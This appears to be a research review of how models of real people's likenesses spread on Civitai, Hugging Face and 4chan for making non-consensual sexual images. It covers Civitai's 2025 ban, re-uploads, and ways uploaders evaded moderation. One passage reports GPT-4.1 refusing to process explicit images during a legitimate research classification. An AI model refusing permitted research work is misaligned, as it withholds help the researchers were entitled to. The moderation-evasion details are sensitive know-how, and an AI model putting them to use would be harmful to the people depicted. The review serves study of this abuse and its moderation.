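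To count the different people the flagged models depicted, Wagner and Cetinic first cleaned up the file names, turning disguised spellings back into ordinary letters and removing version numbers, emojis and technical terms. A name-recognition program then extracted the likely name. The researchers gave this name and the flagged model's tags to three language models, from Mistral, Google and Alibaba, and asked for the person's full name, gender, associated country and up to three professions. They instructed the language models to answer "unknown" if unsure.

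The researchers kept an entry only if at least two of the three language models agreed on the name and country, and all three agreed on the gender. They then removed fictional characters and models trained on several people, and merged entries for the same person. This left 8,243 individuals. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, followed by adult performers among the women and public figures among the men. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan were the most common countries, and many of the Japanese subjects were voice actors.

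As Wagner and Cetinic point out, the method can only identify people who appear in a language model's training data. It would label an adapter of a neighbour or a former classmate "unknown" and exclude it. The true number of people is probably higher than 8,243, and the missing people are those with the smallest public profiles. The filters also discarded an unknown share of the models, so it would be wrong to divide 33,804 by 8,243 and conclude that each person had about four models.

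Wei and colleagues had found almost the same number of names, 8,297, when the site had only 13,516 flagged models. They used a single language model to read the models' descriptions, and it returned names for about 75% of the models. Their results include some fictional characters. The two figures are similar because the later study filtered more strictly, so the similarity doesn't mean that makers had stopped adding new people.

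Among the "Celebrity" models, Hawkins and colleagues counted 1,165 with a tag for Instagram, 504 for YouTube, 317 for Twitch and 287 for TikTok. A platform tag doesn't mean that someone is obscure, since some users of these platforms have audiences of millions. But one person with both the Instagram and "Celebrity" tags had fewer than 10,000 followers, which shows that uploaders used "Celebrity" very loosely.

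### The rise after Flux

The number of new "Celebrity" models on Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 a month by December. Among the Flux adapters that Hawkins and colleagues examined on Civitai, the share depicting real people rose steadily and reached 44.3% of those uploaded in December.

The researchers had hand-labelled only adapters with "Flux" in the name and at least 250 downloads. An adapter uploaded in December had only a few weeks to reach that threshold, so the December figure covers only those that reached it quickly. If adapters depicting famous people reached it faster than others, their true share was lower.

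Civitai as a whole was also growing. Wagner and Cetinic counted 3.5 million images posted there in July 2024 and 5.5 million in December. Flagged models made up no larger a share of the whole site in January 2025 than in December 2023. A likely explanation is that people who already made identity adapters moved to Flux early and in large numbers, so they made a large share of the adapters for Flux without increasing their share of the site.

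Hawkins and colleagues offer two reasons for Flux's appeal: its images were better than those of earlier open models, and its design made it cheaper to customise with adapters. The first is more convincing, because cheap adaptation was not new. Wei and colleagues found that in December 2023, eight months before Flux appeared, 84.4% of the models on Civitai were already LoRA adapters or a close variant, and thousands of them depicted real people. A more lifelike base model, however, gives makers of existing adapters a reason to retrain them.

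### A small number of uploaders

The 34,439 "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts, an average of about 12 each. One account had uploaded 975 models, and almost half of the accounts (1,397) had uploaded only one.

The accounts with one model contributed 4% of the total, and the most active account contributed a little under 3%. The other 1,406 accounts uploaded about 93% of the models, an average of about 23 each. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hubs could slow the supply by banning users as well as deleting models. On these figures, banning the most prolific uploader would have little effect, but a moderation team could review 1,400 accounts one at a time. A ban would not remove copies that others had already downloaded, and a banned user could open a new account. There may also be fewer uploaders than accounts, because one person may have several.

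Other parts of this trade are similarly concentrated. In *Monet*, Wang and colleagues identified 7,372 developers of models offering restricted uses, 14 of whom had each made more than a hundred. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* reports that 20% of the users who posted bounties on Civitai made about half of all requests, and that requests for real people were more concentrated than other types.

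### Captions left in adapter files

Tags and flags record what a model's uploader or host says it is for. The software that makes an adapter file writes training records into it, and these can show what kind of pictures the maker used.

Training an adapter requires a caption for each picture. Writing captions by hand is slow, so most people use software to generate them from the pictures. The training software may leave a list of the captions in the finished file, with the number of times each appears. In one record that Wagner and Cetinic reproduce, the tag "sword" appears 51 times and "kimono" 49 times across 108 training images.

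The captions also show which software generated them. One widely used program, CLIP Interrogator, writes descriptive sentences and has no explicit sexual terms in its vocabulary. The main alternatives get their vocabulary from Danbooru, an image board for anime drawings, and produce strings of short tags. Danbooru's users have created more than 35,000 tags, including a great many for sexual acts and body parts but comparatively few for subjects such as nature.

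Wagner and Cetinic identified the software this way for about 11,000 of the 40,000 most downloaded models. More than 70% matched Danbooru's vocabulary and 14% matched CLIP Interrogator's. They recorded the software as unknown if a file had no captions or fewer than five matching terms.

About half of the models with readable captions had at least one tag from Danbooru's sexual category. Roughly 5.6% had tags that usually refer to sexualised drawings of minors, and 2.1% had a tag for rape. These figures cover models of every subject, and anime is one of the most common themes on Civitai, so they don't measure how common these tags are among models of real people.

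The published result for models of real people is narrower. It shows that 42.6% included tags from Danbooru's vocabulary. The figure reflects which captioning software was used, not what the photographs contained, since the same program would describe an ordinary portrait with tags such as "red dress" and "white background". Wagner and Cetinic are concerned that the vocabulary carries the habits of an online community with a strong interest in sexual drawings into models of real women, even if the maker never intended it.

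A more direct test would be to count sexual tags only in the files of flagged models. An adapter whose captions repeatedly mention nudity was probably trained on nude pictures. For a model of a real person, this would be much stronger evidence of purpose than anything on its page, though not conclusive, because tagging software trained on drawings can mislabel photographs. Finding no sexual tags would prove even less, because a maker can remove the tags from the file, and a user can combine an adapter trained on clothed portraits with one for sexual content.

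The sample also under-represents models of real people, because Wagner and Cetinic chose files by popularity and Wei and colleagues had found that these models received fewer downloads than average.

### Inferring a sexual purpose

Hawkins and colleagues found that 4,998 of the "Celebrity" models (14.5%) had the tag "sexy" and 2,975 (8.6%) had a tag for adult performers. Only 77 (0.2%) had the tag "nude", and 46 had "nsfw" ("not safe for work", which marks sexual or graphic material). About three quarters of the models had none of the sexual tags that the researchers list, or more if some models had several.

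"Sexy" is also a weak signal that a model is intended for NCII. Across Civitai, Wagner and Cetinic found it on 21% of models tagged "woman", a higher rate than among the "Celebrity" models, but on only 1.3% of adapters tagged "man". They suspect that creators add popular tags to attract visitors. The word therefore reflects how the site presented women in general.

The other "red flags" that Hawkins and colleagues list are similarly mixed. The word "porn" occurs 765 times in the descriptions of "Celebrity" models, but some of those passages ask users not to make pornography. A few descriptions are much clearer, such as one in which the uploader wrote that explicit training images had biased the model towards explicit results.

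In the hand-labelled sample, 257 models of real people, about 12%, also counted as sexual. Most of this overlap arises because the researchers' rules put every model of an adult performer in the sexual category. None of the 130 Flux models in the overlap had an explicitly sexual word in its name. A performer's consent to appear in pornography does not extend to fabricated pornography, and a model of a performer may well be used to make NCII. But the researchers applied the label in these cases because of the subject's profession, not because of anything they saw the model produce.

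To explain why few models have explicit tags, the Oxford researchers suggest that some uploaders may have disguised a sexual purpose, since advertising it would have invited removal under Civitai's rules. This is plausible, so the number of models with explicit tags can't be treated as an upper limit on the number made for sexual purposes. The number without those tags can't be used to estimate how many more there are, because makers with no sexual purpose would leave them out too.

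Wei and colleagues' images offer some independent evidence. About 10% of the 50,843 posted images made with models of actresses had Civitai's NSFW label, compared with 3% for male actors and 19% for performers in pornography. The label may also cover violence or revealing clothing. But Civitai banned sexual images of real people, which gave users good reason not to post them, so the posted images probably understate what people made in private.

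The same study shows that a model's label reveals little about the images people make with it. More than 88% of the images labeled NSFW came from models without that label, because users can often get sexual images from a general model by asking for them. Wei and colleagues accept that a likeness is not abusive in itself, and contrast a satirical picture of a politician with a naked picture of a celebrity, but their data show that the same model file can produce both kinds of image.

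*Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), the announcement of the Oxford study, makes the strongest claim about purpose. It describes an explosion of models "intended for the creation of non-consensual, sexualised images of women". The paper itself supports this for many of the 34,439 models but not for all of them. Its limitations section explains that the researchers generated no images, to avoid adding to the abuse, and so could not tell how sexual or realistic the results would be. Their finding about consent to the use of a person's likeness is firmer. They saw no sign on the pages they examined that any subject had agreed to the model.

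(During the study Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, which develops image models of its own. The announcement states that Google neither funded nor contributed to the research.)

### What downloads measure

The models were downloaded nearly 15 million times, an average of about 433 downloads per model. The hundred most popular averaged over 14,000 each and together accounted for almost a tenth of the total. Download counts don't measure how many images people made with the models.

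Models of real people are downloaded less often than other models on Civitai. In Wei and colleagues' data, a model of a real person had been downloaded 582 times on average, compared with 1,539 times for other models. In the Oxford sample, models of real people made up 35% of the Flux adapters on Civitai but received 21% of the downloads, and for Stable Diffusion the figures were 11% and 8.5%. Sexual models that did not depict a particular person were much more popular. A less popular model can still harm the person it depicts, since one user is enough to make and circulate an image.

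Posted images give even less evidence of use. Half of the models of real people had seven or fewer images on Civitai, and the average was 11, compared with 28 for other models. The models of real people averaged 582 downloads, so most users evidently either made no images or did not post them there. Public data cannot distinguish between these two groups, and the second would include anyone making NCII.

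Comparing the hubs is harder still because Civitai reports downloads since a model's release, while Hugging Face reports only those of the past month. Flux models of real people had 721,705 downloads on Civitai, nearly ten times as many as the 75,632 on Hugging Face. But Flux had been available for only about five months, so the Civitai figure amounts to roughly 144,000 a month, less than twice the Hugging Face figure. Hugging Face's monthly rate per model was higher. This conversion is rough, since makers uploaded the adapters at different times and automatic software can inflate the counts, but it supports Hawkins and colleagues' warning that the monthly figures may make Hugging Face look better than it should.

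These counts exclude models that their makers kept on their own computers or shared in private groups. Hawkins and colleagues therefore regard their results as a fraction of the whole, and expect the worst material to be among what they could not see. That seems right for models of private individuals, whose makers have little reason to publish them on a site where people look for models of film stars. Nobody can calculate the number of unpublished models from the published ones.

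## Civitai's 2025 ban and the re-uploads to Hugging Face

In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, saying that the payment companies it was negotiating with required the ban. The site had hosted about 34,000 such models around the start of the year. By mid-July, volunteers had uploaded copies of more than 5,000 deleted models to Hugging Face, which had no rule that clearly covered them.

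### The rules before the ban

Civitai had always forbidden users to make sexual images of real people on the site. But it allowed identity adapters that could help produce such images elsewhere, including adapters of private individuals. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, an article for 404 Media, Maiberg (2025) reports that some users combined these adapters with models of particular sex acts and posted the results on porn sites, Telegram and social media. In the groups where they traded these images, members linked to the Civitai pages so that others could use the same models.

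A maker could keep an identity adapter within the rules by showing only clothed portraits on its page, because Civitai mainly checked the page. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), a progress report for the child-protection group Thorn, describes how the site looked for models that depict minors. Software examined each model's name, tags and sample images, but Civitai didn't test what a new model could generate before hosting it. Such a test would not have settled whether an adapter of an adult could be used to make sexual images, since an identity adapter may produce nothing sexual on its own.

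Reporting a model was also difficult, because the user had to supply evidence that the model had made the offending image. Someone who finds a fake nude of herself on Telegram usually can't tell which model files were used to make it.

Hugging Face built its rules around consent. It wrote in *Announcing our new Community Policy* that it wanted to address consent in "how people's identities and expressions are represented". Its content policy forbade sexual content used for harassment or "created without explicit consent". 404 Media pointed out that the policy did not explicitly forbid models that reproduce a real person's likeness. An identity adapter whose page had no sexual pictures or description therefore did not clearly break either hub's rules.

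### Tips and bounties

Besides its leaderboard and low-value tips, Civitai encouraged these models through bounties. A user described the model or image they wanted and offered a sum in Buzz, and other users competed to supply it. Soon after the feature's launch, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported at least one bounty for a person with no significant public presence online.

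*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* covers 4,847 public bounties from 15 October 2023 to 30 January 2025, every one that researchers at Indiana University and Stanford could retrieve. Civitai rated the example images on each bounty's page from PG to XXX, and the researchers classed a bounty as "not safe for work" (NSFW) if any image was rated R or above. A language model, GPT-4.1, then picked out requests for real people, and a human annotator checked each one.

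They confirmed 323 such requests, about 7% of the total. Of these, 289 were for women and 31 for men. Actors were by far the largest group, followed by influencers, adult performers, artists and models.

Only 24 of the 323 requests were rated NSFW, which is probably an undercount. GPT-4.1 refused to process the most explicit images, so the researchers searched only titles and descriptions in the NSFW group and would have missed requests that showed a real person without saying so in the text. The rating also had the same weakness as the rule on preview images, since a requester who wanted an identity adapter for making NCII could illustrate the request with ordinary portraits. Most bounties of all kinds (2,984) asked for adapters, which the requester could keep using indefinitely.

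NSFW bounties paid $6.00 on average and other bounties $5.30, over a hundred times the roughly four cents a "Celebrity" model earned in tips. The researchers didn't publish a separate average for requests for real people. Total payments were about $27,000, which they consider a minimum because some requesters discussed paying additional entrants outside the system. These are small sums for a site with around 12 million monthly visitors, and it's hard to believe that Civitai kept the feature for the revenue from requests for real people.

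Civitai put a notice on many of the requests for real people, allowing only "worksafe" images and non-commercial use and offering the person depicted a way to have the request removed. The notice appeared on 86% of the ordinary requests and 14 of the 24 NSFW ones. Those 14 were still online when the researchers collected them, although the subject had been identified as a real person. The researchers couldn't tell whether software or the requesters had triggered the notice. Some of the 14 may not have been sexual, because Civitai's R rating also covers graphic violence.

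In four requests, the user claimed to want a model or image of themselves or their spouse. One said the pictures showed his wife, but only after other users had questioned the request. Civitai had no procedure for checking such a claim, and the woman had no way to confirm or deny it.

Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, nine months before it banned the models. Requests continued, and some were still on the site when the study appeared in January 2026. The rule may have reduced the number of new requests, but the researchers didn't publish separate counts for the months before and after it.

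### Payment companies and the ban

Civitai had changed its practices under outside pressure before. It once used the company OctoML to run its image generator. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, OctoML executives had said that some of the images OctoML was generating for Civitai "could be categorized as child pornography". Both companies introduced new safeguards after 404 Media reported this.

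In 2025, payment processors, the companies that handle a website's card payments, pressured Civitai to restrict its content. In early May, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also stopped creators from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find.

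These concessions didn't satisfy the processor, which Civitai has not named, and it cut the site off later that month. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that from 23 May users would not be able to buy Buzz or start new memberships by card.

Civitai announced the ban on 22 May. It covered every model and image of a real person "regardless of context or rating" (*Policy Update*, 2025). This included private individuals as well as celebrities, and even fan art of a film character if it showed the actor's face. Models of real people were no longer allowed even if their preview images were clean. Because Civitai no longer separated harmless likenesses from harmful ones, it also deleted models that people had made for satire or portraits.

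The announcement said removal was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and had to be complete within the week. It also cited two laws as a reason, the European Union's AI Act and the American Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week. Skadden's *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the American law forbids knowingly publishing intimate images of people who have not consented and requires platforms to remove such images when users report them.

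The payment companies' demand explains the ban better than the law does. The Take It Down Act covers images, and Civitai's rules already forbade sexual images of real people. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a July 2025 article in the AI publication Transformer, noted that neither the United States nor Britain had explicitly banned distributing the tools. The payment companies' requirement extended to the models and came with a deadline. However, their side of the negotiation isn't public, and new laws may have contributed to their caution.

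Under Civitai's ban, uploaders were to keep access to their own files for a short time, but other users lost access almost at once. Five days after the announcement, Maiberg searched the site and found that models of real people were already gone. Members of a Telegram channel for making NCII had urged one another to download as many as possible, then complained that they were too late.

Other users had started archiving models earlier, after the restrictions of early May made them think more might follow. Some had begun an archiving project on the chat service Discord. The project soon had over 100 members, one of whom said that "many thousands" of models could no longer be saved. Because Civitai tightened its rules gradually, the archivists had about two weeks to copy models, but the sudden removal at the end limited what they could save.

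### The copies on Hugging Face

In mid-July 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 of the deleted models were on Hugging Face. The archiving group had grown to hundreds of members, and some shared a program for copying Civitai models to Hugging Face in batches. They gave the copies generic titles that didn't identify the subject, so a moderator couldn't tell from the pages whom the models depicted, and a search for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them.

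The reporter could identify the copies because Wagner and Cetinic had recorded Civitai's metadata before the ban. They supplied a spreadsheet listing each deleted model's name, former Civitai address and hash. The archivists ran a separate website that matched the same details to the copies on Hugging Face, so that members could find what they wanted. The reporter looked up entries from the spreadsheet on that site and followed the links.

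The spreadsheet showed that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so the copies on Hugging Face amounted to about a tenth of what Civitai had removed. The true share may have been higher, because the reporter could find only models that were both on the researchers' list and in the archivists' index. The 50,000 figure is well above the totals for the turn of the year, but five more months of uploads at December's rate of about 2,400 new "Celebrity" models a month would account for most of the difference.

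Hugging Face could have made the same match without reading any model pages. A list of hashes from Civitai or the researchers would have been enough to find every exact copy among its files. 404 Media asked Hugging Face whether and how it planned to moderate the models, but received no reply.

The models were still on the site when Transformer checked more than a week later. Its reporters found dozens with explicit file names, built to produce pornographic images of named female celebrities. According to their file names or descriptions, most of the adapters they examined were meant for use with particular pornographic checkpoints. At least one was for sexual images of a teenage-looking version of an actress.

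These files breached the policy much more clearly than a plain identity adapter would. Whether the policy covered all 5,000 copies was debatable. 404 Media had observed that models of real people need not have a sexual purpose, and that two of the copies depicted Vladimir Putin, whom users might want to mock. But Hugging Face's existing rules were sufficient for files whose names showed a pornographic purpose, and Hugging Face failed to enforce them.

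When Transformer asked for comment, Hugging Face's head of communications said the company was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and invited people to report such content. She didn't answer when Transformer asked whether the company also looked for it unprompted. Transformer then sent the company the addresses of the models it had found. By 24 July Hugging Face had removed some but not all of them, and a brief further search found many more from the same accounts.

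Just a few accounts appeared to have uploaded much of the material, and one user's profile mentioned the archiving project. Closing those accounts would have removed a large part of the collection, whereas the models on Civitai had come from far more uploaders. Hugging Face had not banned the prolific uploaders as of Transformer's last update.

Civitai's ban doesn't account for everything Transformer found. The model of the teenage-looking actress had been on Hugging Face for almost five months, since well before the ban, and Hawkins and colleagues had also found identity models there before it. The 5,000 copies certainly came from Civitai, but the matching doesn't show when each was uploaded to Hugging Face, and a few may have been on both sites all along.

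### Blocking known models

Hubs can stop some abusive uploads. The best evidence concerns models built to make child sexual abuse imagery, which Civitai and ten other AI companies have promised to keep off their services under an initiative led by Thorn. When Civitai confirms a user's report of such a model, it removes the model and adds its hash to a blocklist. It then rejects any identical upload and automatically checks its existing models against the list every day.

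Thorn (2025) published Civitai's October 2024 figure of over 400 blocked attempts to upload models of this kind. Portnoff and Simpson give 380 for the period up to April 2025. A running total can't fall, so Civitai must have corrected the number or changed how it counted. Either way, the total is a few hundred in a year. Civitai also reported removing 258 such models that were already on the site. Thorn didn't audit these figures.

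The blocked uploads show that people try to post known abusive models and that a hash list stops them with little effort. They don't show how many altered copies got through. They also don't measure action against NCII of adults, though they are easily mistaken for it. The closest figure for that is the 19 nudification services removed. Civitai had explicitly banned tools for undressing people by January 2025, and its moderators enforced the rule by periodically searching titles and descriptions.

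The same kind of blocklist would work for identity adapters. Civitai had a hash for each of the 50,000 models it deleted, and could have used these to reject re-uploads and shared them with other hubs. Thorn already shares a list of hashes of models made for child abuse imagery, which Invoke, an image-generation software company, uses to block uploads. Civitai's announcement of the ban didn't mention any similar arrangement for likenesses of adults.

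Civitai has also tried measures short of deletion. It keeps some models on its own servers, where users can generate images but can't download the file, and where the site can filter prompts and results. It also adds small components there that suppress unwanted concepts in a model's output. Of 282 models it removed because they could produce child abuse imagery, it restored 15 after adding safeguards. Hosting identity adapters this way would have let users keep making portraits and satire, but not combine the adapter file with a pornographic one at home. This approach depends on good filters, however, and Civitai put the accuracy of its detection models for minors and sexual content at 75–80%.

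Moderation takes staff and money. Civitai told Thorn that about a quarter of its development time went into moderation tools. It also said that the number and variety of uploads remained a problem, and that the lack of testing before release could delay the discovery of abusive models.

### The rules in late 2026

The ban is still the most recent rule Civitai has announced on the subject: "Real-person likeness content is no longer permitted on Civitai." The announcement was still on the site a year later. In it, Civitai also said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, which could allow "compliant likeness models" to return. Users described some bounties as pictures of themselves or a spouse, which shows why verification would have to involve the person depicted and not just the uploader.

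The ban is hardest to enforce when a model depicts someone who isn't famous. Maiberg doubted that automated systems could detect such a model, and a moderator can't tell from a stranger's portrait whether the person is real. An uploader who leaves out the name has a good chance of going unnoticed.

Hugging Face has a rule about sexual content and consent but none about likeness as such. In May 2026 its policy still prohibited sexual content "created without explicit consent", according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page on a site that monitors companies' terms. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action". For cases outside its listed categories, the company says "we hold consent as a core value", a principle that would allow it to remove identity adapters if it chose to. Uploaders must reduce the risk of misuse before they post a model, but as ConductAtlas summarises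 it, this duty covers child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, not sexual images of adults.

Hugging Face's enforcement remains uneven. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 the company took down a language model that its maker had openly marketed for cyberattacks, but left up others from the same account whose safeguards had also been removed. It didn't explain the difference. In July 2025 it had similarly deleted individual files without acting against the uploaders.

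Stokel-Walker's article links to a June 2026 Transformer report about nudification tools on Hugging Face aimed at senior American political figures. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA capables de créer*, reported that in July 2026, after an audit of image editors on the site, France's children's commissioner referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities.

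### Fewer casual users, but an intact supply

The ban made identity adapters harder to come across. Before it, anyone could search Civitai for a name and compare sample images. The copies on Hugging Face had no recognisable titles, so a visitor who had never heard of the archive was unlikely to find one.

The ban changed much less for people who knew where to look. Transformer's reporters said that finding the models "was not difficult", because the archivists' index was public and easy to search. The ban therefore probably deterred casual users more than committed ones, including those who make NCII in quantity. One prolific creator did complain on Telegram that the removals "really affect me", but this was a single comment from the first few days.

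Makers also lost their audience, which may matter more in the long run than the deleted files. An archive covers only people whom someone had already modelled by May 2025, and it has no leaderboard, tips or bounties to encourage new models. Maiberg expected makers to move to a competitor, and many did go to a similar site, Tensor.Art. But 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that in July 2025 Tensor.Art also restricted pornographic content and models of celebrities, again because of payment processors, though the site described the restriction as temporary. Payment companies can put pressure on several sites at once, so they could still affect the displaced models after Civitai's own rule no longer applied.

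The ban probably reduced the making of NCII, because it removed the easiest route to the models and the rewards for producing them, but the size of the reduction is unknown. Archivists re-uploaded a tenth of the models, and if they saved the popular ones first, their copies could have met much more than a tenth of the demand. The hundred most popular "Celebrity" models had accounted for almost a tenth of all downloads of such models.

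To measure the ban's effect properly, a researcher could use the file hashes to compare each model's monthly downloads on Civitai before the ban with the total for its exact copies on other sites afterwards. Counting newly made identity adapters on all the main hubs with one method would show whether makers had stopped or moved. The researcher would also need a comparison group, such as models of cartoon characters, because Civitai stopped taking card payments the day after it announced the ban, and this alone may have driven users away.

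Even these figures would not count the images, which people make on their own computers. Reports of new NCII to helplines and social networks measure the harm more directly, but they seldom include which model made an image. Civitai has the download records from before the ban, and Hugging Face has those for the copies on its site, but neither company has published them in a form that would allow the comparison.

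## Deleted models still in circulation: two studies of 4chan

The hubs' records end when a user downloads a model. But some users post the images they make on public forums, where they also exchange links to models. Two research groups collected such posts from 4chan, a lightly moderated forum where most people post anonymously, and traced the images and links back towards the hubs.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a 4chan board called Adult Requests. Users there posted a photograph of someone they wanted to see undressed or in a sexual scene, and other users sometimes replied with the result. Over the 41 days from 27 January to 8 March 2026, the researchers collected 3,661 threads containing 80,366 posts and 49,874 image and video files.

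Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, covered an earlier period, 9 June to 21 November 2025. They collected 282,154 posts from a long-running series of threads on 4chan's "random" board about making NCII, and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities for sexual AI content. They analysed only the text, so their evidence is about what people shared and taught each other.

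### Picking out the abusive images

Many of the images on Adult Requests were source photographs or memes. Cui and colleagues first filtered out images with no sexual content. They then ran the rest through a commercial classifier from Hive AI and kept the 13,539 images it rated as more than 50% likely to be AI-generated.

Hive's classifier often misses pictures in which AI has replaced only the clothing, because the face and background still come from a real photograph. So the researchers trained a second classifier on 103 photographs from the board, each paired with an undressed version. They ran it on the sexual images that Hive had rated as real and found another 2,363 altered images.

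They checked a random sample of 200 videos and found that over 98% were AI-generated sexual content, so they counted all 8,203. The total came to 24,105 items, about a third of them videos.

The undressing classifier made no mistakes on its 42 test images, but that is too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent. More importantly, no step checks whether the person shown is real, so a generated picture of an invented woman would count too. Most of the subjects probably are real, since the board's users were asking for alterations to photographs, but the total is a count of sexual images and videos made with AI, whether or not they show real people.

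### Tracing the images to a base model

Cui and colleagues also tried to identify the model behind each of the 13,539 fully generated images, using the top-ranked candidate from Hive's classifier. Versions of Stable Diffusion, including Stable Diffusion XL, accounted for 42.4% of the images (about 5,740), though the paper's abstract gives 42.7%. Flux accounted for 15.3% (about 2,070). For each video, the researchers classified five frames and took a majority vote. They attributed two thirds of the videos to Wan, an open video model.

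They had chosen Hive because earlier research found it the best automated tool for telling AI images from real ones. Identifying which model made an image is a different task, and they reported no test of how often Hive's first candidate is correct. They also left out the 2,363 undressed images because they considered attribution unreliable for them. Stable Diffusion's share of all the images would be 36% if it made none of these and 51% if it made all of them.

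Even a correct attribution identifies only the model family, not the adapter or checkpoint. It also doesn't show that the user downloaded anything, since a nudification website can run an open model on its own servers. The threads contained links to such websites as well as to models.

The researchers argue that people on the board used the models they shared there, because the linked models and the images had similar base models. Stable Diffusion XL was the base of 35.9% of the linked models and Flux of 29.5%. This is weak evidence, because the same two families are popular everywhere on the hubs and Flux's share of the links was almost twice its share of the images. More persuasive evidence is that Stable Diffusion XL accounted for 36.4% of the images of celebrities but only 18.2% of the others, as one would expect if people were using the many celebrity adapters available for it.

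### Links to deleted models

Cui and colleagues collected 4,216 working links to models, some from the threads and some from guides users posted there. They then looked more closely at the models whose publishers described them as sexual.

| Linked models | Number |
|---|---|
| All working links | 4,216 |
| Explicitly sexual models | 1,451 |
| Identity adapters among the sexual models | 864 |
| Sexual models shared through one archive (98.7%) | about 1,432 |
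| Archived models first published on Hugging Face or Civitai (99.6%) | about 1,426 |
| Archived models deleted from the original site at least once (63.0%) | about 902 |

(The last three numbers are calculated from the published percentages.)

The 864 identity adapters depicted 492 people, and 98.6% of the adapters were of female celebrities. Explicit labels were far rarer among the "Celebrity" models on Civitai, but the forum's links would be expected to include more openly sexual models because people there chose them for making NCII. The 2,765 models without a sexual description may include more identity adapters.

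The archive is a public site that stores models removed elsewhere. Cui and colleagues withhold its name to avoid sending it visitors. Its near-monopoly may partly reflect how they gathered the links. They didn't report how many links came from the guides, and a single guide pointing to the archive could have supplied a large share.

The 902 deletions were not all moderation decisions, because uploaders can also take down their own models. The other 530 or so models had no recorded deletion, so most were presumably still on Hugging Face or Civitai as well. Many of those may have been fine-tunes for sexual content that depicts no particular person, which the hubs often allow.

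Cui and colleagues didn't report how many of the deleted models were identity adapters, but their totals give a range. The sexual models included 587 that were not identity adapters. Even if all 587 were deleted, at least 315 of the 864 identity adapters must have been deleted too. The hubs or uploaders could also have deleted all 864, so the share of identity adapters removed from the hubs could be anywhere from just over a third to all of them.

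### How often deletion fails

The 63% is the share of archived models that someone had deleted, not the share of deletions that fail. A large share is to be expected in an archive of removed models. The researchers also counted only links that still worked, so a model that disappeared completely after its deletion could not enter their sample.

The failure rate is the number of deleted models that survive divided by the number of all deleted models. If the 902 were the only survivors, the archive could look the same whether the hubs had deleted 1,000 sexual models in total, a failure rate of 90%, or 45,000, a failure rate of 2%.

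The number of deleted models still available is also unknown, because the sample covers only models that people linked to on one board over six weeks. The archive may hold many more. A fair test would be to list models before they are deleted and search for each one afterwards. 404 Media's comparison of Civitai's deleted models with the copies on Hugging Face was close to this, but it covered only one destination. A researcher could check the same list of hashes against the archive.

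The study establishes that users of a forum devoted to NCII could still reach hundreds of sexual models with one click after the original host had removed them. Cui and colleagues conclude that hubs should concentrate on preventing publication rather than on deleting models later. Prevention would help, since nobody can archive a model that was never published. Closing the archive could also help, because it would break almost all the links to sexual models in the sample, at least until someone rebuilt it.

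Other channels would be harder to close. Medeiros and colleagues examined the guides that users posted at the start of each new thread on the random board, and found torrent links to 156 adapters of 141 female celebrities, but no adapters of men. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so no central host can delete it. One user explained that a prolific maker shared adapters only by torrent "because he is American".

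Deletion still caused some inconvenience. In July 2025 a user complained that people had been making new private adapters since Civitai's ban, but that adapters of two particular celebrities could not be found. Mentions of models, adapters and other resources on the random board rose in July and August 2025, which Medeiros and colleagues interpret as possible displacement from Civitai. Because their data begin in June, after the ban, the researchers cannot show whether those levels were unusual compared with earlier months.

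### How newcomers learn

Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 posts on the random board asking someone to generate an image, of which 62 (0.4%) received a reply with an image or a useful resource. On Adult Requests, Cui and colleagues matched 3,814 of 16,876 requests (22.6%) to a result. The boards had different purposes, but the studies also counted results differently. Medeiros and colleagues looked for direct replies, while Cui and colleagues used face recognition to search the whole thread for an abusive image of the same person. The second method could count an image posted for another reason.

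People who couldn't get an image from others could learn to make their own. Medeiros and colleagues describe one user who asked how to label the training pictures for an adapter, received a tutorial from another user, and later posted a generated image. The researchers call people who teach others "educators". Posts by educators made up only 1.3% of the total.

To see whether teaching led to new makers, the researchers had to rely on the 391 users who posted under a name, since more than 95% of posts were anonymous. Of these users, 172 posted generated images, and 71 of the 172 had first appeared in some other role, usually as participants in the discussion. Forty of the 71, or 56.3%, had interacted with an educator before posting their first image. (The University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* (2026), an article announcing the study, misstates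 this as the share of educators who had helped others to advance.)

The result fits the idea that teaching leads people to make images, but doesn't prove it. The researchers don't compare these users with those who never began making images. If half of those had also talked to an educator, the contact would explain little. Someone who has already decided to make images is also more likely to ask for help.

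Cui and colleagues found a similar overlap between people who made abusive content and people who taught others. They identified 61 named accounts that had each posted at least five abusive items. Together these accounts posted 4,981 items, about a fifth of the total, and the most active posted 780. Seventeen of the 61 also gave technical advice, such as on hardware or training adapters. Some used their free images to advertise paid work on private channels.

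On Reddit, by contrast, people mostly promoted finished services. Medeiros and colleagues found 54 commercial nudification apps there, and two thirds of the users who mentioned one also posted a referral link, which could earn them credits. Users mentioned the random board's most popular checkpoint only 18 times on Reddit, compared with 1,049 times on the board itself. Acting against model files would therefore directly affect the people on 4chan who run models themselves, but would affect Reddit's users only if it also reached the companies behind the apps.

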